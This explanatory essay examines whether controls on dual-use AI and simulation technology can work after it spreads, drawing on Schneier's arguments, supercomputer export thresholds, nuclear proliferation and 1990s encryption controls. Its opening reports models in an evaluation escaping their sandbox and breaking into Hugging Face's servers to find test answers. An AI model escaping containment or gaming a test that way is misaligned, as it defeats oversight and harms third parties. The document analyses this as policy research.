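# Can access to dual-use AI and simulation technology be controlled once it has spread? The "genie out of the bottle" argument

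## The argument that control is futile, and the terms needed to test it

The "genie out of the bottle" argument holds that once a dangerous technology has spread, attempts to restrict it are pointless and policy should concentrate on defence. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches public policy at Harvard, made this argument in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, published in *Foreign Policy* on 30 July 2026 with the subtitle "Attempts at control are futile. Policy should now turn to defense." Earlier that month, OpenAI had tested how well its models could turn software flaws into working attacks, in a closed environment without internet access and without the usual safety filters. The models escaped the environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

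The argument concerns *dual-use* technology, which can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes. For example, AI tools for biology speed up drug discovery, but the Belfer Center at Harvard warns that they can also reduce the expertise, time and cost needed for a biological weapon. Much dual-use technology is also *simulation technology*, meaning computers and software that predict how a physical, chemical or biological system behaves, so that users need fewer real experiments. A program that calculates the course of a nuclear explosion, for instance, replaces some test detonations.

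### Schneier's premises

Schneier does not number the steps, but the essay comes apart into four premises and a conclusion.

1. Equivalent capability is already available elsewhere. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Mythos too good at finding software flaws for general release. The Czech company Aisle then reproduced its flaw-finding results with a smaller, cheaper model and a better harness, the ordinary code that steers a model and gives it tools. Schneier puts any remaining American lead at a few months.
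2. Nobody can recall a released copy. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an *open-weight model*: anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. If someone wants to use it for an attack, Schneier writes, nothing can stop them.
3. Controls bind only some countries and only some models. Most rules end at a national border, and most technical controls work only on a *hosted model*, which people reach through the servers of its developer or a cloud provider, who can monitor use and cut it off. Anthropic's Fable is a hosted model. When the US government barred foreign nationals from it in June 2026, the company could shut it off for everyone, as Schneier recounts in *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves* (2026). Moonshot could not do that to the copies of Kimi K3 on other people's machines.
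4. Controls deprive defenders of tools. Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to analyse the break-in, because their filters blocked the work, and its staff turned to a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2.
5. Therefore policy should turn to defence. Defenders need the best AI there is, and Washington should make clear that it will not ban models with strong cyber capabilities.

Schneier considers a wide range of measures futile: access restricted to selected users, export controls on models and chips, refusals to answer certain kinds of request, mandatory kill switches, and pauses in AI research.

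The four premises are factual claims, and some hold up better than others. The premise that nobody can recall a released copy is beyond dispute. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell made the same point in 2023, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, and used it to argue for restriction, saying that developers of high-risk systems should sometimes keep the weights to themselves. The decision to release a model matters more because control over it is nearly useless afterward.

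The claim of equivalence is weaker. Aisle reproduced only the finding of flaws, whereas in July the OpenAI models also chained flaws together and worked their way through the networks of two companies. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver of the incident was a research model that the company never meant to release; Schneier had taken the unreleased model in the test to be GPT-6. OpenAI expected outside models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities "soon", which implies that the capability behind the incident had not yet spread.

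Schneier says that *most* controls apply only nationally and *most* miss models that people run on their own machines, yet concludes that *all* of them are futile. Export controls on chips restrict the hardware a developer needs to build a model, so they are largely unaffected by whether users later run that model at home or in the cloud. They may fail for other reasons, but that would need a separate argument. Schneier's remaining reason, that every control ignores the pace of AI development worldwide, does apply to all of them. It is also the hardest to test, because a fast pace shortens the delay a control causes without showing that the delay is useless.

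Controls do hinder defenders, as Hugging Face documented after it was attacked. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company had to submit large volumes of genuine attack commands for analysis, and that the providers' filters could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. It also states that this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. OpenAI (2026) later admitted the company to its programme for vetted defenders, so at least part of the difficulty came from where the providers had set their restrictions, which they could change. Such programmes only partly address Schneier's longer-term worry that newer models will attack software written by older ones, and that anyone confined to older models will fall behind.

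Moving from these premises to the conclusion requires a judgement about the relative value of prevention and defence. *Prevention* keeps a capability, or an input needed to use it, from people who would misuse it, as when a supplier refuses a suspicious order for DNA. *Defence* reduces the harm misuse can do, as a vaccine or a software patch does. Even if all four premises were true, a preventive measure could still be worthwhile if it delayed something terrible by a year and imposed little burden. People who agree on the facts do reach different conclusions. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in August 2026, looked at the same incident and sided broadly with Schneier, while Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, used it to call for outside oversight of what AI companies do with unreleased models.

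Schneier's other 2026 essays also stop short of calling control futile. In June he wrote that a ban could at best delay the problem briefly, with open models less than a year behind, but that the delay "might be useful" if people used it to work out what to do. He doubted they would, because no body was able to coordinate them. In May, in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, he had predicted that AI would favour defenders in the long run, because they can find and fix flaws as part of writing software. He was more worried about the short run, because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing one, and many systems never receive a patch. Taken together, the two essays make a delay of some months look fairly valuable, because it falls in the period when attackers have the advantage. That holds only if defenders get the tools in the meantime, which is the July essay's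 main concern.

Schneier supports some regulation. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposed curbs on the power of the large technology companies and public control over where AI is used. The argument that control is futile applies to restrictions on what models can do and who can have them.

### Three claims inside the metaphor

The escaped genie metaphor conflates three claims: that people cannot unlearn what they know, that nobody can restrict access to the capability, and that nobody can prevent the harm. The first claim is nearly self-evident, and much of the argument's force comes from treating it as equivalent to the other two.

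Knowledge can be public while the ability to use it stays rare. According to the October 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, protocols for developing biological weapons may already be online, but specialised knowledge and laboratory skills have historically been among the barriers to such weapons. An open-weight model is different because the downloaded file is both knowledge and a working tool, and its user may need to learn very little. Losing control of the information then comes close to losing control of access, though a large model still needs expensive hardware to run.

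Access can spread without harm following. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser and fixed them. An attacker who later obtains an equally good model cannot use those 271 against an updated browser. Raghavan and Schneier (2026) observe in *AIs as Modern Genies* that people sold earlier technologies, from the tractor to the industrial robot, as inevitable, but that this "was an illusion" because laws, unions, standards and courts eventually shaped how people used them. Tractors remained available. Raghavan and Schneier add that this shaping usually came after considerable preventable damage.

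The metaphor is also ambiguous because Schneier uses "genie" both for a capability that has spread and for an AI model that grants a wish literally but against its intent, as when King Midas's food turned to gold. The July incident involved the second kind. The developer failed to contain its own model, which no outsider had stolen or downloaded. The incident is therefore strong evidence of how capable such models have become, but weak evidence about whether access controls keep them from criminals.

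### The chain from idea to harm

Someone who knows how a weapon works must still complete several steps before they can hurt anyone with it. For a biological attack, the attacker first needs design knowledge, which covers which agent to use and how to go about the work. The attacker then needs practical skill, such as a technician's ability to see that a culture is failing and rescue it. The next requirements are materials and a laboratory, followed by production, which means making enough of the agent. *Weaponization* is the engineering that turns a harmful substance into something its makers can store, deliver and rely on. The final step is delivery, which brings the weapon to the victims.

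Different writers cut the chain differently. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, separates a planning phase (ideas, research plans, money) from a phase of physical execution (materials, production, weaponization), and marks the crossing from one to the other. OpenAI uses five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The structure is the same in each version, and it is multiplicative, because the attacker has to get through every step. If p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the second having completed the first, and so on, then the chance of completing all six is

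P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six chances is one half. Then P is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. If an AI model raises two of them to 90%, P rises to about 5%, roughly three times as much, even though the other four steps are as hard as before. A tool can therefore add to the danger without helping an attacker with every step, a point that *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) makes about ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. The paper judges that ESM3 could ease four of seven steps, and it calls that judgement subjective.

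The same arithmetic can favour control. If a measure cuts the probability of one of the remaining steps from one half to one in twenty, P falls to about 0.5%, well below where it started. Such measures work best at a *chokepoint*, a step that most routes to misuse must pass through and that few suppliers control. Buying made-to-order DNA from a company is a candidate. A chokepoint loses its value if attackers find a way round it, and an AI model that suggested such ways would also weaken it.

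AI affects some stages of the chain more than others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that language models help mostly with ideation and the informational side of magnification. Protein-design tools bear more on enhancing the agent, and laboratory automation on acquisition and formulation. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence a Double Edged Sword*, from the US National Defense University, goes further and argues that optimisation software could also lower the traditional barriers to weaponization, such as keeping an agent stable and protecting it from heat and ultraviolet light. If so, the physical end of the chain is less safe than its history suggests. Only experiments can settle how far that has happened.

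A cyberattack skips most of the physical steps. Its materials are a computer and a connection, production means copying a file, and delivery runs over the network the victim already uses. The remaining requirements are mostly knowledge and skill, and software can supply both. Schneier tells this history in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, a claim that was plausible only because of their skill. Later "script kiddies" understood little and ran tools that others had written, and as the tools spread, the number of possible attackers grew. AI continues the trend, since a model can also adapt the tool when it fails. The models that broke into Hugging Face went from leaked credentials to administrator-level access in two days, faster than any biological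 programme moves.

Schneier based the futility argument on cyberattacks, where the chain is short and consists almost entirely of information, which spreads more easily than anything else in a chain. Extending the conclusion to pathogens or nuclear weapons assumes that their longer chains are equally open, and the essay's premises don't support that assumption.

The main controls and defences sit at different points along the chain:

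| Step | Biological attack | Cyberattack | Controls and defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design knowledge | Choosing an agent and planning the work | Finding a flaw and a way to exploit it | Refusals, selected access and unreleased weights; patching the flaw first |
| Practical skill | Growing, handling and testing the agent | Running tools and coping when they fail | Monitoring of hosted models; vetting of laboratory staff |
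| Materials and laboratory | Samples, DNA, equipment | A computer and a connection | Screening of orders, export controls, customer checks by cloud providers |
| Production | Making enough of the agent | Copying a file | Laboratory oversight and inspection; no real counterpart for software |
| Weaponization | Keeping the agent stable and usable | Little beyond the code itself | Intelligence work and policing |
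| Delivery | Exposing people to the agent | Sending the code over a network | Disease surveillance, vaccines and treatment; intrusion detection and backups |

Export controls on AI chips act before the first row, by restricting the ability to build a powerful model. None of the entries provides complete protection. American oversight of research, for instance, applies mainly to federally funded work, which leaves a gap around private laboratories. CSET therefore recommends layering safeguards across several steps.

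Controls near the top of the chain, closer to the core capability, also tend to block more legitimate use along with the misuse. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use trade-off. For example, a language model that refuses every mention of violence can't help someone analyse a war novel. Anderljung and Hazell prefer to reduce harm downstream where possible. They accept restrictions on capability mainly where the possible harm is especially severe, where other measures do too little alone, or where developers can target the restriction narrowly. Unlike a blanket claim that control is futile, this test allows the answer to differ between technologies.

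Five questions help to settle whether control was futile in a given case.

1. What spread? A published paper, a program, a file of weights and a trained specialist give an attacker very different amounts of help.
2. What did not spread? Skill, materials or hardware may have stayed scarce long after the information was everywhere.
3. What slowed misuse? The barrier may have been a rule that somebody enforced or simply the difficulty of the work, and only the rule counts as evidence that control succeeds.
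4. What did the control cost? The bill can include lost research, lost sales, and defenders whom the control locked out along with the attackers.
5. Did defenders use the time? If a control buys a year and nobody patches a system or stocks a vaccine, the same harm arrives a year later.

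## Nuclear weapons design and supercomputer export controls

The United States restricted exports of powerful computers throughout the Cold War and for years afterwards, partly to make it harder for other countries to design nuclear weapons. The policy was based on two assumptions, that designing such a weapon was difficult and that a powerful computer made it much easier. Livermore, a laboratory in California that designs American nuclear weapons, had secretly investigated the first in the 1960s.

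### The Nth Country Experiment

France tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960, becoming the fourth country to have one. American analysts could not tell which countries would be next and began to write about the "Nth country" problem. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Nth Country Experiment began at Livermore a year later. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute, has collected the records the government has released about the experiment.

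The laboratory picked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a "credible" nuclear weapon from published sources. The explosion had to be large enough to matter militarily, so that even a few of the weapons would change a small country's foreign relations. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a staff job. The physicists could read anything in the open literature and ask for unclassified computing and technical help. They held security clearances because American law treats a weapon design as secret from the moment somebody produces it, but the rules required them to avoid classified material. The committee that supervised them communicated with them only in writing, because an experienced designer's facial expression could have given away an answer.

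The managers expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of effort, and put the design through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They then toured government agencies to brief officials, still without knowing whether they had succeeded. James Frank, a weapons designer, had edited the report. After the final briefing, at Livermore, he told them that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a lorry.

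Outsiders can't really check that verdict because the government has withheld the report's main conclusions and most of its technical content, and has heavily censored a critique by two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain. Some experts doubt that the designers' confidence was justified, according to the Nuclear Museum. The participants also recorded possible security leaks inside the laboratory and in the literature they read, but the censors removed the details, so it is unclear whether leaks compromised the experiment. Frank himself did not think that just any three physicists could have done it. Livermore hired selectively, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

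The experiment also produced only a design on paper. The three designers assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and plutonium, and an appendix to the report estimated what these would cost. Plutonium was the main expense. The facilities to produce it would cost about $60 million to build (around $600 million in today's money) and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that design knowledge was within reach of a capable outsider in 1967, but no evidence about materials or production.

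### What a computer adds to a weapons programme

Dobson and Selden believed their weapon would work without a test explosion, but they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing." Thermonuclear weapons use fusion and are much more powerful. This difference in the need for testing explains most of what computers contribute to a weapons programme.

Designing a first, simple nuclear weapon takes very little computing. The Manhattan Project, which built the first American atomic bombs, used mechanical calculators. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, noted that any personal computer of its time was significantly more powerful than those calculators. It rejected the common belief that designing a nuclear weapon takes enormous computing power, saying this "is not and never was true".

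More advanced weapons require both substantial computation and measurements from real explosions. No computer in 1995 could simulate a weapon from fundamental physics alone, so designers filled the gaps in their programs with approximations drawn from test results. A country with test records can adjust its program until the output matches explosions it has already measured, then place some trust in the program's predictions for a slightly different weapon. Without such records, it cannot check the program's results, and a faster computer only produces unverified answers sooner. Goodman and colleagues concluded that test data mattered more than high-performance computing.

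The US Department of Energy reached a similar view in a June 1998 study, summarised in *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO). The department expected faster computers to help China's programme most, particularly if a treaty banned all nuclear tests. It thought India and Pakistan could make better use of mid-range machines now that they had their own data from weapons tests the month before. Russia stood to gain less because it had a long testing record, although simulation could raise its confidence in its existing stockpile. A country new to nuclear weapons would probably manage only simple designs, for which a personal computer was enough.

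McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a briefing for Congress, that with simulation, a country that has test data needs fewer test explosions, or none, and can also conceal its progress.

Controls on computers could therefore do almost nothing to stop new countries from getting the bomb, which was the problem Kennedy had described. At best they could slow improvements in countries that already had it. American officials still cited proliferation as a main reason for the controls well into the 1990s.

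### From 195 to 190,000 Mtops

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, a committee that coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc. Goodman and colleagues judged that the restrictions on computers worked "beyond reasonable expectations" and found few cases in which a hostile country had secretly acquired and used a powerful Western machine. The Soviet Union's own computers were poor substitutes. The most powerful model it put into series production, in the mid-1980s, could do 94 million calculations per second, while the American Cray-1 of the 1970s peaked at 160 million. The controls denied the Soviet Union hardware, but it still built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons with the help of hundreds of tests.

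Supercomputers were easy to control when a handful of companies sold a few huge machines a year and sent their own engineers to install them. Personal computers were hopeless to control, and the government lifted export controls on the first of them in January 1985. Officials then had to distinguish between the two kinds of machine, and from 1991 they used a threshold measured in *Mtops*, or millions of theoretical operations per second. They calculated a computer's rating from its hardware, mainly how many operations its processors could perform each second and the length of the numbers they handled. A sale above the threshold needed a licence for most destinations of concern.

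A single number made the rule simple to apply. However, it ignored how quickly data moved between the processors and the memory, which often determines how fast a real problem runs. In December 1997 a group of officials, academics and company representatives found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. (The United States later faced the same difficulty in choosing a measure for AI chips.)

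The thresholds below applied, from 1996, to the group of countries that included Russia, China, India and Israel.

| Date | Threshold in Mtops | Other hardware at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195, agreed with Japan | Some workstations exceeded it by early 1993 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers | Widely sold servers reached 4,000–5,000 in mid-1995 |
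| July 1999 (announced) | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Clusters of ordinary computers reached about 70,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | The fastest mass-market chip managed 3,000–4,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | A popular 32-processor server reached about 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in under eleven years, equivalent to doubling every 13 months. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops. In 1996, exporting any of them to a military buyer in China would have required a licence.

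A competitive processor cost billions of dollars to develop, and only the makers of personal computers and workstations sold enough machines to recover the money. Builders of large computers therefore stopped designing their own processors and instead linked together many ordinary ones, so anyone could buy the parts of a supercomputer. In 1993 an employee of Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton, who was visiting the company, to lift export controls whose limits its workstations now exceeded. A year later Silicon Graphics was selling an 18-processor machine for $1.2 million and a two-processor version for $128,000. The owner of a small machine could add processors later without the seller knowing.

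A buyer could also connect ordinary computers into a *cluster* instead of buying a supercomputer. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system of controls ineffective because clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 Mtops, above the threshold of 28,000. Officials at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India had the expertise to build such clusters. Running a cluster was harder than building one, since users had to do by hand much of the scheduling and data handling that a supercomputer company's software automated.

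India had started looking for a substitute well before that. In 1986 its weather bureau received a Cray supercomputer under safeguards that kept the country's scientists from using it. Tired of the constraints and the prices, Indian engineers built their own machines from commercially available Western processors, and in 1992 they introduced the Param 8600, the first supercomputer developed in a third-world country. The controls clearly encouraged that programme, but they also held it back. In 1998 American officials still put the Param series at only about 2,000 Mtops.

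Enforcement was patchy too. After the 1996 relaxation, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. American inspectors who visited a buyer could confirm where a computer was but not what its owner ran on it, and China did not allow visits until 1998.

### The controllability test

Goodman and colleagues wanted a way to choose a threshold that did not depend on lobbying. *Building on the Basics* begins from three premises, all of which must hold to justify a control. Some military problem must require a powerful computer, some country of concern must be able to use the answer, and the computer must have features that allow a government to control it.

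The first and third premises can be turned into numbers. Let *A* be the lowest performance at which an application is still useful, which the researchers established by asking engineers for the smallest computer they could manage with. Let *U* be the performance that an importer could get anyway, either from its own industry or from Western machines too common to track. A threshold *T* can keep the application from the importer only if

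U ≤ T < A

If *U* is already larger than *A*, no threshold will work. *A* stays roughly constant for a given problem, or falls as programmers find better methods, while *U* rises every year. Any control of this type will therefore stop working eventually, and the useful question is how long it will last.

Estimating *U* was the difficult part. The researchers looked at six properties of a machine: its size, its age, how easily it could be expanded, how many were in use, whether dealers sold it, and the price of the cheapest version. A refrigerator-sized server that thousands of customers have bought through dealers is far harder to track than one of a dozen machines that need special cooling. As a rule of thumb, they treated a popular model as uncontrollable two years after its launch, when second-hand copies began to circulate. This put *U* at about 4,200 Mtops for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and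 7,600 for 1997.

Goodman and colleagues put the computing power needed to design a first-generation nuclear weapon (*A*) below 1,500 Mtops. The level that could no longer be controlled (*U*) was nearly three times that in 1995, so the control could not work. They advised against trying, because obvious failure would damage the credibility of other export controls. Another group of military applications needed about 7,000 Mtops. *U* was below that in 1995 and 1996 and above it in 1997, so a threshold just under 7,000 would have protected those applications for about two years. Others, such as defending ships against cruise missiles, needed about 10,000 Mtops. The researchers expected *U* to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, which gave those applications perhaps a year or two more.

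The study is less clear about advanced nuclear weapons. It put the minimum computing power for second-generation designs at 1,500 Mtops, which importers could already get, but also said that computer controls might significantly impede such designs. Both can be true only if computing power well above the minimum makes a large difference, which the study doesn't show. The lack of test data would have stopped most countries, and hardware controls don't affect access to that data.

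A second GAO report titled *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the estimate of *U* itself, saying the researchers had offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. They had never calculated what tracking would cost, and their estimates of the number of units at which it became difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. American companies and their subsidiaries still dominated the world market. GAO found that Russia, China and India could not readily buy machines above 2,000 Mtops from other countries without restrictions, and it received no evidence that any country had secretly upgraded an American one. A later GAO report on export controls noted that the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", on which the policy now rested, appeared in neither law nor regulation.

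The dispute was about what "uncontrollable" meant. GAO asked whether foreign competitors would sell the same machines, and in 1998 they mostly would not. Goodman and colleagues asked whether American sellers could keep track of their own machines, which depends on cost and effort and is much harder to measure. Their evidence was thin, as GAO said, but they correctly saw that control was getting harder. Their forecast turned out too cautious because it largely left out clusters, which were the basis for GAO's own conclusion in 2000.

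Clusters were only a partial substitute. They suit problems that divide into nearly independent parts, such as code-breaking, but perform poorly when every part of the calculation constantly depends on results from the others. Partly for this reason, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, could still call the controls viable, "although much weaker than in the past". By then they were struggling to find applications that passed all three parts of the test.

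The main burden of the controls fell on American computer companies, and the government reduced it by raising the thresholds. It issued 395 computer export licences in the 1995 fiscal year and 42 in 1997. Nobody seems to have established what the controls achieved. GAO found in 1998 that, except for nuclear weapons uses, the government had not determined how particular countries might use the machines or what performance levels they would need. The Pentagon said nobody had asked it for a threat assessment before the government relaxed the controls in 1996.

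### Whether nuclear weapons could be "uninvented"

*Tacit knowledge* is practical skill, such as riding a bicycle, that people learn by doing and from one another, and that written instructions do not fully convey. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on it, and that the weapons could therefore be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". If countries stopped designing them and the last designers retired without training successors, the documents would survive, but anyone who started again would have to rediscover part of what the designers had known. If MacKenzie and Spinardi are right, a profession can lose knowledge even if none of its members forget it, and the claim that people cannot unlearn what they know needs amending.

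Their evidence came from the history of weapons programmes and from designers' recollections. In an article for The Independent, they wrote that the Manhattan Project's physicists had expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Frank made a similar point when he introduced the Livermore experiment to officials in the 1960s. After the war, many people had believed that a spy could carry the secret away on a few sheets of paper. Frank thought that stolen blueprints might reveal some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

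The Soviet bomb is a partial test of this. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy four years later. The Soviet Union lacked enough plutonium for a bomb for most of that time, so the delay supports Wigner's view at least as well as MacKenzie and Spinardi's, even though four years seems a long time to follow a detailed description.

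The Nth Country Experiment is harder to reconcile with the argument that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge. Livermore deliberately cut the three physicists off from experienced designers, so they can have picked up very little tacit knowledge, yet they produced a design that an expert considered workable. A defender of the argument can reply that the physicists never had to build anything, and that practical skill matters most in building.

 

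Designing a bomb again would also be easier than designing the first one. Dobson and Selden pointed out that, unlike the wartime scientists, they knew a bomb was possible and had two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis treats the importance of tacit knowledge as an open question and puts enriched uranium or plutonium first in a list of what a country needs.

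Most of the testimony about tacit knowledge comes from weapons designers, who have reason to describe their own judgement as irreplaceable, especially when budgets or test bans are under discussion. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, acknowledges that the significance of tacit knowledge is always open to debate and that the disagreements correspond to social interests. A more modest version of the idea survives in Ritchie (2023), *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, which treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside its materials and institutions.

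### Fissile material and the Khan network

A nuclear explosion requires *fissile material*, which is enriched uranium or plutonium. The National Security Archive says access to it is still the most significant barrier to proliferation, almost sixty years after the Livermore experiment. Nobody can download or copy it, and making it takes expensive industrial plants that employ hundreds of people and are hard to hide. A country that has enough for one weapon must produce as much again for the next. These properties make fissile material a chokepoint in a way computers never were. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons disagree about whether AI has any input as scarce.

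Nuclear weapons would be difficult to build even without any policy, and rules make it harder. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons accept international inspectors who account for their nuclear material. The main suppliers have also coordinated their export restrictions since the 1970s. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, well short of the 15 or 20 that Kennedy warned about. The rules are only part of the reason, because many countries that could have built a bomb decided they were safer without one or relied on an ally's.

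The network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan got around the chokepoint on fissile material by selling the means to make it. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers home to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for its own weapons. From the late 1980s, he and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through middlemen and workshops in several countries. This technology consisted of drawings, components and advice, all of which can spread. The trade was hard to catch with export controls because many of the parts had ordinary industrial uses and passed through countries with weak enforcement.

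Libya bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design but lacked the engineers it needed to use them. It had not enriched any significant quantity of uranium by October 2003, when Western governments intercepted a shipload of components on its way there, and it gave up the programme that December. Iran had more engineers, but nineteen years passed between its first purchase of centrifuge designs from the network in 1987 and its announcement in April 2006 that it had enriched uranium. It had suspended the work for part of that time under diplomatic pressure.

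## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

Encryption software requires no scarce material comparable to enriched uranium. Anyone with a copy can make another for free, the mathematics is in textbooks, and the software runs on ordinary computers. If the futility argument is right about any technology, it should be right about encryption. Schneier was one of the experts who opposed giving the government access to encryption keys during the American dispute over encryption in the 1990s.

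### Encryption as a munition

An encryption program scrambles a message using a *key*, a secret number, and only someone with the right key can unscramble it. If the method is sound, an eavesdropper can do little better than try one key after another, so the protection depends on the key's length in bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and every extra bit doubles that number. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with an $83,000 graphics computer. The computer would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and, at the same speed, about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key.

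Until the 1970s the most advanced encryption methods were secret, and their users were mainly soldiers, diplomats and spies. American law therefore listed encryption products as munitions, and a company needed a State Department licence to export one. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their work on public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate securely. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes this as the breakthrough that put encryption within reach of ordinary people and businesses.

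The government wanted to go on reading foreign communications. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council report by a committee that had talked to senior officials, described two purposes behind the export controls. They were meant to delay the spread and use of strong encryption, which in this debate meant anything above 40 bits, and to let the government monitor and influence commercial products, since companies had to submit them for approval. Intelligence officials accepted that their ability to eavesdrop would shrink in the long run whatever they did. Officials had only hoped to slow the spread of encryption, so its eventual spread doesn't show that the controls failed.

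### PGP and the Clipper chip

In early 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let anyone encrypt email. Somebody posted it on the internet that June, and people around the world were soon using it. Officials regarded posting software online as exporting it, and customs agents visited Zimmermann in February 1993, according to Reason's *Code Blues* (1994). He faced up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The government dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone. Zimmermann had maintained throughout that he did not put the program on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

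The investigation did nothing to retrieve the copies, but it may have frightened other people, particularly companies, which had more to lose than a lone programmer. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, thought the threat of prosecution was more than enough to keep the industry from building strong encryption into its products. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) also gives a first-hand account of the government's attempt at a compromise.

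In 1992 AT&T announced a device for encrypting telephone calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hurriedly designed an alternative called the *Clipper chip*. The White House announced the chip in April 1993 and adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. The chip encrypted calls well, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key, divided between two agencies. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could ask both agencies for their halves and decrypt the call. This arrangement is called *key escrow*. Manufacturers were free to export products that contained the chip.

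In 1994 Blaze found that a user could keep the Clipper chip's strong encryption while making the government's copy of the key useless. He thinks the flaw only hastened Clipper's end. A database of everyone's keys would have been a very attractive target, and Clipper required a special chip when software could do the same job for almost nothing. Criminals had no obvious reason to choose a product that the police had announced they could decrypt. AT&T was the only company to bring a full product to market. Officials kept proposing software versions of key escrow for several years, without success. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists the explanations scholars have offered for this failure, including legal challenges, opposition in Congress and growing public knowledge of cryptography, and finds little work on how much each mattered. Clipper is weak evidence that controls are futile, because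 buyers rejected it before anyone could see whether it worked.

### The 40-bit limit and its removal

From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. The limit for public-key encryption was 512 bits, because those keys must be longer to give the same protection. The National Research Council's committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and suspected a political compromise. Like the performance thresholds for supercomputers, the limit was fixed while computers kept getting faster. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit message in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, and remarked that many people had access to as much computing power.

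The limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened the products Americans used at home. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with strong encryption and offered a 40-bit version for download. Most of its American users had the 40-bit version because downloading was more convenient. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so many preferred selling one weak version everywhere to maintaining two.

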